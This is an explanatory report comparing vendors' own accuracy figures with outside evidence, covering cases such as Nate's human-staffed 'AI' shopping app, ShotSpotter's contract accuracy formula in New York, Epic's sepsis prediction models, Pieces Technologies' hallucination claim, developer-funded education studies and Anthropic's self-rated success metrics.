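According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger answered that "success" ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target users. He said he was looking only at the automation and leaving aside problems such as failed credit cards and out-of-stock items. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later. Excluding such problems can raise a success rate substantially, as with the invented refund agent. But if people were completing virtually all the orders, as the SEC alleges, leaving out failed cards could not have produced a rate above 90%.

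The same employee had also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to go through. That could not show whether software or a contractor had placed the order, because a pair of trainers would arrive either way. The SEC further alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. Investors can learn little about ordinary service from a test if the vendor can recognise the tester.

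Nate tracked its automation rate, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to an "automation rate dashboard" and told employees to keep the figure secret, sometimes on the grounds that it was a trade secret. According to the SEC, he also told the automation engineers not to discuss the AI's progress with other employees. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to him in a message that the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate completed a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

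From the autumn of 2021, automated "bots" completed a significant portion of Nate's purchases, so the automation rate did not stay at zero. But the bots worked only on websites Nate had specifically trained them on, and Saniger had dismissed bots in his pitch to investors because they crashed whenever a shop changed its site. Investors would therefore have learned little from an accurate automation rate from late 2021 about whether Nate had the technology it advertised.

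MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond and allowed to live in Spain. In June 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel's client note *The First Real Test* (2026) described both cases as still in their early stages. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November. There were no reports of a verdict or guilty plea by early December.

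### How the gaps came to light

The people who used the products did not expose either discrepancy. A restaurant could count how often its employees had to take over an order, but Presto's rate measured the same thing, so an honest count might well have matched it. To discover the remote workers, a restaurant would have had to ask Presto how the system worked. Bloomberg Law described Checkers and Carl's Jr. as enthusiastic about the labour that AI drive-throughs saved.

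Even an analyst who covered Presto's shares had taken "non-intervention" to mean that no human at all stepped in, and learned otherwise from the November 2023 filing. The SEC's investigation prompted Presto's disclosures, and reporters then publicised them. In Nate's case, press coverage came first, with an article in *The Information*, a technology news site, that cast doubt on the company's use of AI in June 2022. Nate failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

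### Why the law protected investors first

The main provision in the Presto case, Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, forbids obtaining money through untrue or misleading statements of important facts "in the offer or sale of any securities". A fact is important if a reasonable investor would care about it. Presto raised about $49.8 million from a share offering as part of its merger, and another $9.5 million in May 2023, while making the statements at issue. Nate was a private company, but it was also selling shares, so the SEC had authority over Saniger's statements to investors.

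Quinn Emanuel describes these cases as part of a longer series. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI capabilities they lacked. The SEC also accused the former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, of inventing results for software that was supposed to detect fake ad views. Kubient had told investors that the software prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, but the SEC said the company had no data to support this. Quinn Emanuel considers Saniger's case the first over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. Judges have therefore had little opportunity to decide how loosely a company may use a term like "automated".

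A restaurant that subscribes to Presto Voice is buying a service, so Section 17(a)(2) does not cover its purchase. The SEC's order gave the restaurants no compensation, and they benefited mainly because Presto's corrections to its shareholders were public. Their contracts protected them more directly. Presto's two most significant voice contracts set minimum service levels, and one could be ended at two months' notice and the other restaurant by restaurant. But a vendor can use remote workers to help meet a service level, so a restaurant can be protected from bad service and still not know who is taking its orders.

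Buyers can look to other laws. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) counts 13 actions by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, over deceptive AI claims, and notes that competitors can sue over false advertising. Still, a buyer's loss is harder to identify than an investor's. Drive-through customers got their food and Nate's users got their trainers, although some of those users might have objected to a stranger in a call centre handling their billing details.

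## ShotSpotter in New York: an accuracy standard that ignored false alarms

New York Police Department (NYPD) officers went to the scene of each alert from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and recorded what they found. The department could therefore check the alerts against its own records, whereas a restaurant's records would not have revealed Presto's remote workers. But the accuracy score in the department's contract with the vendor did not include the officers' findings.

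ShotSpotter detects and classifies sounds, and people decide what to do about them, so it is not an AI agent. Its history is still relevant to agents because a public auditor used the customer's records to recalculate the performance of an automated system in daily use. It is unclear whether ShotSpotter counts as AI at all. In *ShotSpotter* (2026), its policy on using the system, the NYPD removed a statement that ShotSpotter uses no artificial intelligence, after public comments pointed out that the term has no standard definition.

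The system has more than 2,000 microphones around the city. When at least three of them pick up a sharp bang, they send a short recording to a review centre run by the vendor, SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until April 2023). Reviewers there are supposed to decide within a minute whether the sound was gunfire, and they reject most sounds. If a reviewer decides that a sound was gunfire, the police receive an alert with the location and the number of shots, and officers go to look.

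### The contract's formula

When the NYPD renewed its contract in 2021, it added a performance standard. ShotSpotter had to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered and locate it to within 25 metres, leaving aside silenced guns and the smallest ammunition. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula for the score:

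published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

Published alerts are the alerts SoundThinking sends to the police. A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the system failed to detect. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed as some other noise. SoundThinking supplied the number of alerts and the police supplied the numbers of missed incidents and false negatives, so the vendor did not control the whole count. If the score for any borough fell below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, SoundThinking owed the city two weeks' fees for that borough.

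In January 2022, shortly before the penalties took effect, SoundThinking sent 102 alerts in Manhattan. The system missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two others. The score was 102 ÷ (102 + 18 + 2), or 84%.

Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the 102 alerts were right. A false alarm adds one to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom, which raises any score below 100%. SoundThinking could have reached 90% that month in two very different ways:

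| Manhattan, January 2022 | Alerts | Missed or dismissed shootings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 102 | 20 | 84% |
| If the system had caught eight more of the shootings | 110 | 12 | 90% |
| If it had sent 78 more false alarms | 180 | 20 | 90% |

The police would probably have noticed 78 extra false alarms, but the same incentive applies to every doubtful sound. Reviewers raise the score by sending an alert, whatever the sound was, and lower it by dismissing the sound if the police later learn of a shooting. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), a press release about the audit, calls this a strong incentive to over-report. The audit contains no evidence that reviewers acted on that incentive.

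The formula is also a poor measure of what the contract promised, which was to detect 90% of gunfire. If only half of the 102 alerts were gunfire, ShotSpotter detected 51 shootings out of 71, or 72%. The number of failures is doubtful too, because the police can report a missed shooting only if they learn of it from a caller or a patrol. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) says that 75% to 80% of gunfire goes unreported to 911. If the 20 known failures were therefore only a quarter of the real total, the score would drop to 102 out of 182, or 56%, even if every alert was correct.

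An alert thus counts as a success without any proof, while a failure counts only after the police confirm a shooting. The alert remains a success in the score even after officers find firecrackers. Intercom at least cancels an assumed resolution when the shopper returns to the same conversation.

### What the police log showed

The Comptroller, New York's elected chief financial officer, audits city agencies. The auditors compared SoundThinking's scorecards with the NYPD Operations Division's log of each alert and its result. They started with July 2022, chosen for its low contract score, and September 2022, the latest month then available. After finding few confirmed shootings, they added January to June 2023.

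An alert counted as a confirmed shooting if the police found physical evidence such as a gun or shell casings, obtained video, found a victim or an eyewitness, or made an arrest on the spot. A 911 call reporting a shooting was also enough. For June 2023 the auditors found:

| Result of the first investigation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
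| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| All alerts | 940 | 100% |

The contract scores for the same month, which SoundThinking attached to its reply, ranged from 90% in the Bronx to 97% in Queens. SoundThinking had not falsified them. Its 2022 scores for Manhattan match the auditors' in every month, and the New York City Comptroller found that the company billed correctly and met its targets most of the time. From April 2022 to June 2024, the company owed penalties for three quarters in Manhattan and one in Staten Island, totaling $90,756, or about half a percent of its fees for the period.

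Confirmed shootings made up 20% of alerts in July 2022, 17% that September and between 8% and 13% in the first half of 2023. Contract scores rose, from between 81% and 91% in July 2022 to at least 90% in every borough throughout the first half of 2023. Issuing more alerts for doubtful sounds would produce this pattern, but so might the season or changes in police work. The auditors examined only eight months, which they chose by judgement, so their figures can't establish the cause.

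Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defender organisation that campaigns against the system, later obtained the log for March 2015 to August 2024 through a freedom of information request. The police had confirmed 16.57% of the 75,266 alerts, which is within the range the auditors found. The NYPD had therefore been recording the results since its first trial of ShotSpotter, and had kept expanding the system without publishing them.

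### Unconfirmed does not mean false

Comptroller Brad Lander said in the press release that "chasing down car backfires and construction noise does not make us safer". This goes further than his auditors' evidence, because the police had classed only 5% of the June alerts as unfounded and could not tell whether anyone had fired a gun in another 82%.

A real shooting may leave no evidence that officers can find within half an hour. A revolver keeps its casings, and a gun fired from a car may drop them inside it. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and officers often cannot get footage from private cameras at night. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) make the same case in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*. The article discloses that William Bratton, a former New York police commissioner, now sits on SoundThinking's board.

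If the police classified the 940 alerts correctly, at least 122 (13%) were gunfire and at most 893 (95%) were, since the other 47 were unfounded. Neither the 13% nor the 90% in the contract can be taken as the system's true accuracy.

Other evidence narrows this range only a little. SoundThinking attached recordings of five unconfirmed alerts and says even an untrained listener can recognise gunshots in them. The recordings suggest that some unconfirmed alerts were real, but the company chose which ones to include, so they cannot show how many. BDS, however, found that alerts rise by 200% to 250% around the Fourth of July and that a smaller share are confirmed. Fireworks are the obvious explanation, although some people also celebrate by firing guns. BDS also cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts that linked 16% of alerts in Boston to fireworks, backfiring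 vehicles and other ordinary city noises.

In its letter, SoundThinking says a data analytics firm, which it does not name, found an accuracy rate above 97% across all SoundThinking customers. If accuracy means the share of alerts that were gunfire, New York's June figure would be below that rate, at 95%, even if every unconfirmed alert was real.

The NYPD told the auditors that detectives may confirm more shootings later, but it does not track how often this happens. It could estimate this much better by following up a random sample of, say, 200 unconfirmed alerts. Independent listeners could also judge the alert recordings, mixed with recordings of known gunfire and fireworks. To measure missed shots, the police could fire test rounds at times and places unknown to the reviewers. Test rounds would not measure false alarms, so a good contract would need a separate measure for each kind of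 error.

The uncertainty also makes it hard to tell how much officer time false alarms wasted. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June 2023 on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, counting one officer per visit, but some of that time was probably spent looking for evidence of real shootings.

### How many minutes does an alert save?

The NYPD and SoundThinking both argue that speed matters more than the share of alerts that are confirmed, because officers who arrive sooner can help someone who is bleeding. When the auditors compared ShotSpotter alerts with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire in June 2023, they found that officers reached the alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner on average (3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds). Publicly available data had suggested a difference of about five minutes. In September 2022, for example, the average was about four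 minutes for ShotSpotter and almost nine for 911, but the 911 average covered all "critical" calls, including burglaries and robberies.

In its reply, published in the New York City Comptroller's report, the NYPD objected that response times for 911 are counted only from when someone calls. That is a fair point, but ShotSpotter response times also leave out the 43 seconds that SoundThinking took on average to review a sound and alert the police. Measured from the shot, the response time was 4 minutes 33 seconds with ShotSpotter, and 5 minutes 28 seconds plus the caller's delay with 911. ShotSpotter therefore saved 55 seconds plus that delay. For it to save five minutes, callers would have to wait just over four minutes on average before calling, and nobody has measured how long they wait.

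The police received no 911 call for 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. ShotSpotter may have been the only reason officers went to those scenes, and neither the contract score nor the average response times capture that benefit.

### Why the customer defended the formula

The NYPD introduced the standard as an extra check on the vendor, SoundThinking, which says that no other customer holds it to one as strict. A police force may reasonably prefer several wasted trips to one missed victim. If the department had said how many false alarms it would accept for each extra shooting detected, the auditors could have tested whether the system stayed within that limit.

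The NYPD instead told the auditors that alerts are useful even when they may be wrong, because officers who respond deter crime simply by being there. It conceded that this effect is hard to quantify. By that reasoning, a false alarm is hardly a failure, and almost nothing in the log could count as evidence against the system.

The NYPD had a stake in a good figure, like the manager who chose a disappointing support agent. It had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter by June 2023 and had publicly praised it. This does not prove that the department's arguments were insincere, but it also resisted publishing the data, saying that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it. The department also said it could not feasibly evaluate the system before the contract came up for renewal, to which the auditors replied that almost six months remained.

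The NYPD had a better answer to the recommendation that it develop a more meaningful standard. It said that it was open to one but that the auditors had not proposed any. The auditors had shown what was wrong with the formula but had not written a replacement.

SoundThinking then cited the support of its customer, the NYPD, as evidence. Its reply repeatedly quotes the NYPD's objections and presents the contract score as a "90% accuracy rate", which most readers would take to mean that nine out of ten alerts are right. SoundThinking and the NYPD had negotiated the formula together, so their agreement about the score was not an independent check.

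The people most affected by false alarms had no part in choosing the accuracy standard. Residents have to deal with officers who arrive expecting an armed person. BDS calculated that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93% more unconfirmed alerts than the citywide average. The auditors found that the NYPD had generally put the sensors where most shootings occurred, which may account for much of the difference. Even so, residents of those precincts have a stronger interest in knowing the false alarm rate than either party to the contract.

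### The renewal

In February 2025 Lander sent the renewal contract back, but not because of the audit, since his office can reject a contract only on procedural grounds. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the contract included an option for an extra year that procurement rules did not allow, and the NYPD had not obtained the necessary legal approvals. SoundThinking replied that the NYPD had asked for the option.

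Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The announcement again describes a contractual "90% accuracy rate" and reports an average of 94% for 2024, but does not mention a limit on false alarms. The NYPD's February 2026 policy shows that the system was still in use.

In summer 2026, the City Council unanimously passed a bill requiring the NYPD to publicly report incidents where someone fires a gun but hits nobody, Parascandola reported in the *New York Daily News*. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 935* (2026), the bill requires weekly reports on confirmed firearm discharges, with the time, place and circumstances of each. The summary does not mention the total number of ShotSpotter alerts, which the public would need to work out what share the police confirmed.

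## Hospital and school software: vendors' results beside outside results

New York's police could not tell whether most ShotSpotter alerts were real, so nobody could work out how accurate the system was. Hospitals and schools have better records, because a hospital usually finds out whether a patient became seriously ill and schools already test their pupils. Outside researchers have used these records to check vendors' claims, often with the same measure the vendor used, so the results can be compared directly.

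Most of the hospital comparisons concern Epic Systems, whose patient-record software has about 41% of the inpatient market. Epic also supplies models that use those records to predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like ShotSpotter, these models only raise an alert, and staff decide how to respond.

### Two ways to score a warning

Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Researchers usually rate such scores by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not.

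Suppose a model gives scores of 80 and 30 to two patients who develop sepsis, and 50, 20 and 10 to three who don't. Pairing each patient who develops sepsis with each who doesn't makes six pairs. The 80 is higher than all three scores in the second group and the 30 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5 out of 6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. The share of its alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the illness is. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model catches 30 of them but also flags 95 of the other 950, then 30 of its 125 alerts (24%) are correct. If the same model distinguishes patients equally well at a second hospital, where only 10 in 1,000 develop sepsis, it catches six and wrongly flags 99, so only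 6% of its alerts are correct.

AUC is therefore a fairer basis for comparing a vendor's test hospitals with other hospitals. But a nurse who answers the alerts will care more about positive predictive value.

### Epic's figures and the outside studies

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. Epic's own figures in the review come from documentation that only people at subscribing institutions can open.

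| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Epic's figures for deterioration and deaths in intensive care almost exactly matched the outside results. Patel and colleagues count the readmission model among those that fell short, because the range of uncertainty around the outside figure (0.68 to 0.73) barely reaches Epic's 0.73. That seems harsh, because one of the five studies covered only patients on antibiotic drips outside hospital, where the AUC was 0.51, and another covered only cancer patients. At the four American hospitals that tested the model on general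 inpatients, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.76, with Epic's figure near the middle.

The choice of patients also explains part of the gap for the end-of-life model. Two of the three studies followed people with cancer, and patients are harder to rank by risk when most of them are very ill. But the third study followed more than 215,000 people aged 65 or over and still found 0.82, against Epic's 0.89.

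The sepsis result is harder to explain away. The three studies produced eleven results, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. If hospitals varied around Epic's figure, some results should have been above it. However, nine of the eleven came from hospitals in a single network and the other two from the University of Michigan, so they are closer to two independent confirmations than eleven.

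Selective publication could also distort the outside figures. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may not publish disappointing results, which would make the pooled AUCs too high. The AUCs could also be too low, since a study that finds fault with a product used in hundreds of hospitals makes a more interesting paper than one that confirms the vendor's claims.

### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 organisations running 731 hospitals were using it. Epic's staff told outside researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting that the new version's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three test sites.

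Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figure was about right for two of the systems and too low for the other two. Andrew Wong and Patrick Lyons, who both worked on this study, had no record of favoring Epic, since they had led two of the three studies behind the first version's poor result.

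The researchers set the alert threshold at each system so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

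Even at Oregon, almost three in four patients the model flagged did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower share of correct flags than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The last row of the table comes from Epic's advice to disregard the model's scores in a patient's first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a blood count, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who already met the definition of sepsis in that hour. This is reasonable, but at Michigan it removed 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of the total, and a hospital needs this lower number to decide how many nurses should still screen patients by hand.

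All four systems had also adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on, so their results might not apply to a hospital that uses it as delivered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the unadjusted version at three Boston-area hospitals, where its AUC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range.

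### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues then scored the same model on the same patients in a different way and got 0.62.

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week has hundreds of scores. Most studies reduce these to one per patient. Tuttle's team took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave the AUC of 0.86, with about six false alarms for each correct alarm.

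For the second calculation, they went through each patient's stay hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight. By this measure, there were 24 false alarms for each correct one.

The usual method inflates the model's score in two ways. It ignores any false alarm that a sepsis patient set off days before falling ill. Also, patients without sepsis typically went home after about five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. A weakness of the hourly method is that its result depends on the chosen time windows. When Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions with a 12-hour window, they got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85, much higher than 0.62.

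The more useful method depends on what the hospital does with an alert. One score per patient is a fair summary if staff put a patient on a watchlist once and then monitor them. If a nurse has to respond to every alert, the hourly count is closer to the nurse's experience. University researchers with nothing to sell had also mostly used the method that makes the software look better.

### Vendor bias, or a different hospital?

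Epic gains from a high AUC, and its figure for each of the older tools is higher than the outside figure. This fits the consistent bias that Bero and Grundy's work on conflicts of interest would lead one to expect. But overfitting, an innocent explanation, could also produce a gap in the same direction. A model learns quirks of the hospitals that supplied its training data, such as how quickly their laboratories return results, and does worse at hospitals without those quirks. This would lower the score of a university's free model as well.

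Hospitals also differ in how easy their sepsis cases are to predict. In the four-system study, the model did best where most cases began in the emergency department (72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at Oregon). An infection that a patient arrives with is probably easier to spot than one that develops after weeks in hospital. A vendor that tested its model at MetroHealth could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.92, but a hospital like Michigan would get worse results.

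The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a prediction could count as correct without giving them new information. Wong and colleagues think this may have contributed to the first version's poor results, along with comparing the model with sepsis labels that were not based on clinical criteria. To check the second version for the same problem, they ignored every score after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

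Even the outside researchers' definition of sepsis depends partly on what staff do. A patient counts as a case only if their organs are failing and someone has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the alert helps make the patient a case and is then counted as correct. Wong's team found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. Tuttle's team avoided it because the model at their hospitals ran in the background and staff never saw the alerts.

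The most revealing evidence about the first version also comes from the four-system study, where the old model ran silently alongside the new one. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at one of the four systems it did as well as Epic had ever reported. This makes it unlikely that Epic invented its figure and suggests that a result from three hospitals was a poor guide to performance at hundreds of others. Epic could have warned its customers of that without changing any of its numbers. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run any such model silently on their own patients first.

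### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Outsiders could check Epic's claims because a hospital can calculate an AUC from its own records. A very low error rate is much harder to check. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' care and draft notes for doctors. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination here is a false or misleading statement in the AI's output.

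In 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals that bought the software. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it, according to Healthcare Dive. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It also said that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement, and that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products or include evidence of a risk to the public.

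Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system checks for errors by picking summaries at random, which a second AI compares with the medical records, flagging any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects them.

Pieces had a practical reason to use an AI for the first step. To be 95% confident that the true rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take one physician more than twelve years of full-time work.

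But the result then depends on how many errors the second AI catches. Suppose a million summaries contain 50 severe errors and the AI flags eight of them. Physicians confirm all eight, and the company reports 0.8 per 100,000 when the true rate is 5. Pieces could have estimated how many errors the AI missed by having physicians read a sample of the summaries it did not flag, but the company's description does not include that step.

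The unit matters too, because if a typical summary has 20 sentences, one error per 100,000 sentences is one per 5,000 summaries. A hospital also needs to know what makes an error severe, and whether an error still counts after a physician has corrected it. Pieces correctly pointed out that the industry had no standard way of classifying such errors, which made it even more important for Pieces to explain its own.

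The settlement imposed no fine. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and limitations of its products. The terms last five years, though Pieces may ask to end them after one year.

A clear definition lets a hospital decide whether the metric is relevant to its patients, but the hospital still has to trust the count. An auditor, whom Pieces would presumably pay, can confirm the count, though even a correct count could mislead if the definition is lenient. A hospital would want both, but the settlement requires only one.

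Healthcare Dive's account of the allegations gives no error rate from the state to compare with the advertised one, so the case does not establish that the advertised rate was false. It does show that a vendor can face legal trouble over an accuracy claim even if it is not selling shares. Unlike the SEC in the Presto case, Texas relied on a consumer-protection law and won disclosures for the hospitals that bought the product.

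### The developer effect in schools

Schools use many products that both the developer and someone else have tested, which is rare in hospitals. The US Department of Education keeps an archive of evaluations called the What Works Clearinghouse, which accepts only studies that meet its quality standards. Many of the programmes in it are classroom curricula or tutoring schemes that involve no software, but they are useful here because their developers face the same conflict of interest as a software vendor.

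These studies report an effect size, which is the difference in average score between pupils who used the programme and similar pupils who did not, divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how spread out they are). If pupils who used the programme average 2 points more and the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.2.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, a summary of a 2020 paper by Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, compares studies that a developer carried out or funded with independent ones. Within the same programme, effects were on average 1.7 times as large in the developers' studies, after adjustment for other differences between the studies. By that average, a programme with an effect size of 0.34 in its developer's study is about as good as one with an effect size of 0.20 in an independent study.

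The ratio should not be used to correct any single study, because some developers' results will be accurate and others further off. It also rests on few direct comparisons. A 2019 draft of the paper, described in The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, but only 18 programmes had both kinds. Within those programmes, the gap was slightly larger, at 80%.

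Lead author Rebecca Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there was probably some fraud, but most developers believe in their products and want a study that presents them well. She often had to contact researchers to find out who had paid for their work, because the studies did not always disclose it.

### Why developers get better results

One possibility is that developers don't publish their unfavorable results. A researcher with a government grant normally has to deliver a report whatever the result, but a company that pays for a disappointing study can keep it private. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold such studies more often than independent researchers do. Wolf suspects that developers relabel a failed trial as a "pilot".

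Developers can also choose which pupils to count. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that excluded struggling pupils from the programme's group if they did not finish, but kept all the weak readers in the comparison group. If two groups of 100 pupils each average 50, and 20 pupils who average 30 are dropped from the programme's group, the remaining 80 average 55. The programme then appears to have raised scores by five points, even if it taught nobody anything. This practice is especially tempting with educational software because its logs show exactly which pupils used it most.

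The choice of test has the most evidence behind it. Developers often write their own tests. In 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes, Cheung and Slavin found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones, according to Best Evidence's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin later examined 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies, according to EdCentral, and also found larger effects on tests made by people with a possible stake in the programme. Differences in study quality or in how well teachers delivered the programme did not explain the gap, and the two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things.

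A developer could fairly reply that a state mathematics test might include two questions on fractions, so a programme that taught fractions very well would hardly affect the score. The developer's own test would detect the improvement. But pupils might also score higher on that test because they had seen a particular phrase or type of diagram in class, and that wouldn't help a school that has to raise its state test scores.

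Researchers have tried to measure how much of the gap comes from a few questions that closely match the lessons. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) analysed pupils' answers to individual questions from 32 randomised trials. Researcher-made tests gave effects 0.14 standard deviations larger than independent tests, and allowing for how unevenly each programme affected different questions reduced the gap only to 0.12. But Halpin, in *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses*, attributed 68% of a larger gap (0.30 against 0.05) to effects on particular questions. So it is well established that researcher-made tests give higher results, but the reason is unclear. Many of the people who wrote these tests were academics with no product to sell, which suggests that the effect does not depend on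 a profit motive.

The explanation most favourable to developers is that they run their programmes better. They know how to train the teachers and notice when a class is doing it wrong, so their studies might show what the programme can achieve. This is hard to rule out, because comparing studies of the same programme doesn't remove differences in how well schools carried it out. Straight Talk on Evidence describes a large trial that counts against this explanation. The trial tested a reading programme called CRISS in 38 schools, and the developer itself trained and supported the teachers, but the programme had no significant effect on an independent reading test.

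Even if developers do run their programmes better, a school may not get the same help. Evidence for ESSA, a Johns Hopkins University website that rates programmes for schools, rejects studies that relied on support ordinary schools cannot get. Under its *Standards and Procedures* (2026), it also rejects studies that count only pupils who used a programme enough. One of the site's reviewers explained in HuffPost that they refused all tests made by developers or researchers. They now accept such a test if the study justifies using it and shows that it is unlikely to favour the programme's pupils. Because Johns Hopkins researchers also develop and evaluate programmes, the site uses an outside reviewer for studies in which the university has an interest.

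These rules do less to address unpublished failures. Wolf and her colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before a study begins, so that others can tell if the results are never published. Evidence for ESSA does not require this, and a trial that finds no significant effect does not count against a programme's rating. A developer can therefore run six trials, succeed in one and still earn a rating. The other five would lower the average effect size that the site displays beside the rating, but only if the reviewers know about them.

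## AI developers' reports on their own models in use, and METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders cannot reproduce the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their models in use, because nobody outside the companies has the millions of conversations behind them. Most of those conversations also have no known correct answer to check the model's work against. Schools and hospitals, by contrast, can compare a developer's claims with their own records.

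Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) introduced five basic measures, which Anthropic's *Economic Research* lists as the complexity of the task, the skill it requires, its purpose, how independently Claude works, and success. Anthropic produces all five by having Claude read anonymised transcripts and answer set questions about each one, so the success rate is Claude's rating of work that Claude did.

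The first sample contained one million conversations from Claude.ai and one million transcripts from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the whole sample dated from November 2025 and that Claude succeeded less often as the work became more complex. The *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) puts Claude's success rate on college-level tasks at 66%. It also reports that Claude sped up these tasks by a factor of 12, compared with nine for high-school-level tasks.

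A failure rate of 34% removes most of a twelvefold speed-up. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and five minutes with Claude. If the user has to do the task by hand after each failure, the average time is 5 + 0.34 × 60 minutes, or about 25 minutes. Using Claude is then about 2.4 times as fast as working by hand, assuming the user notices every failure.

Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of how much AI would raise productivity after taking failures into account. A company that only wanted a flattering figure could have withheld the success rate or left the forecast unchanged.

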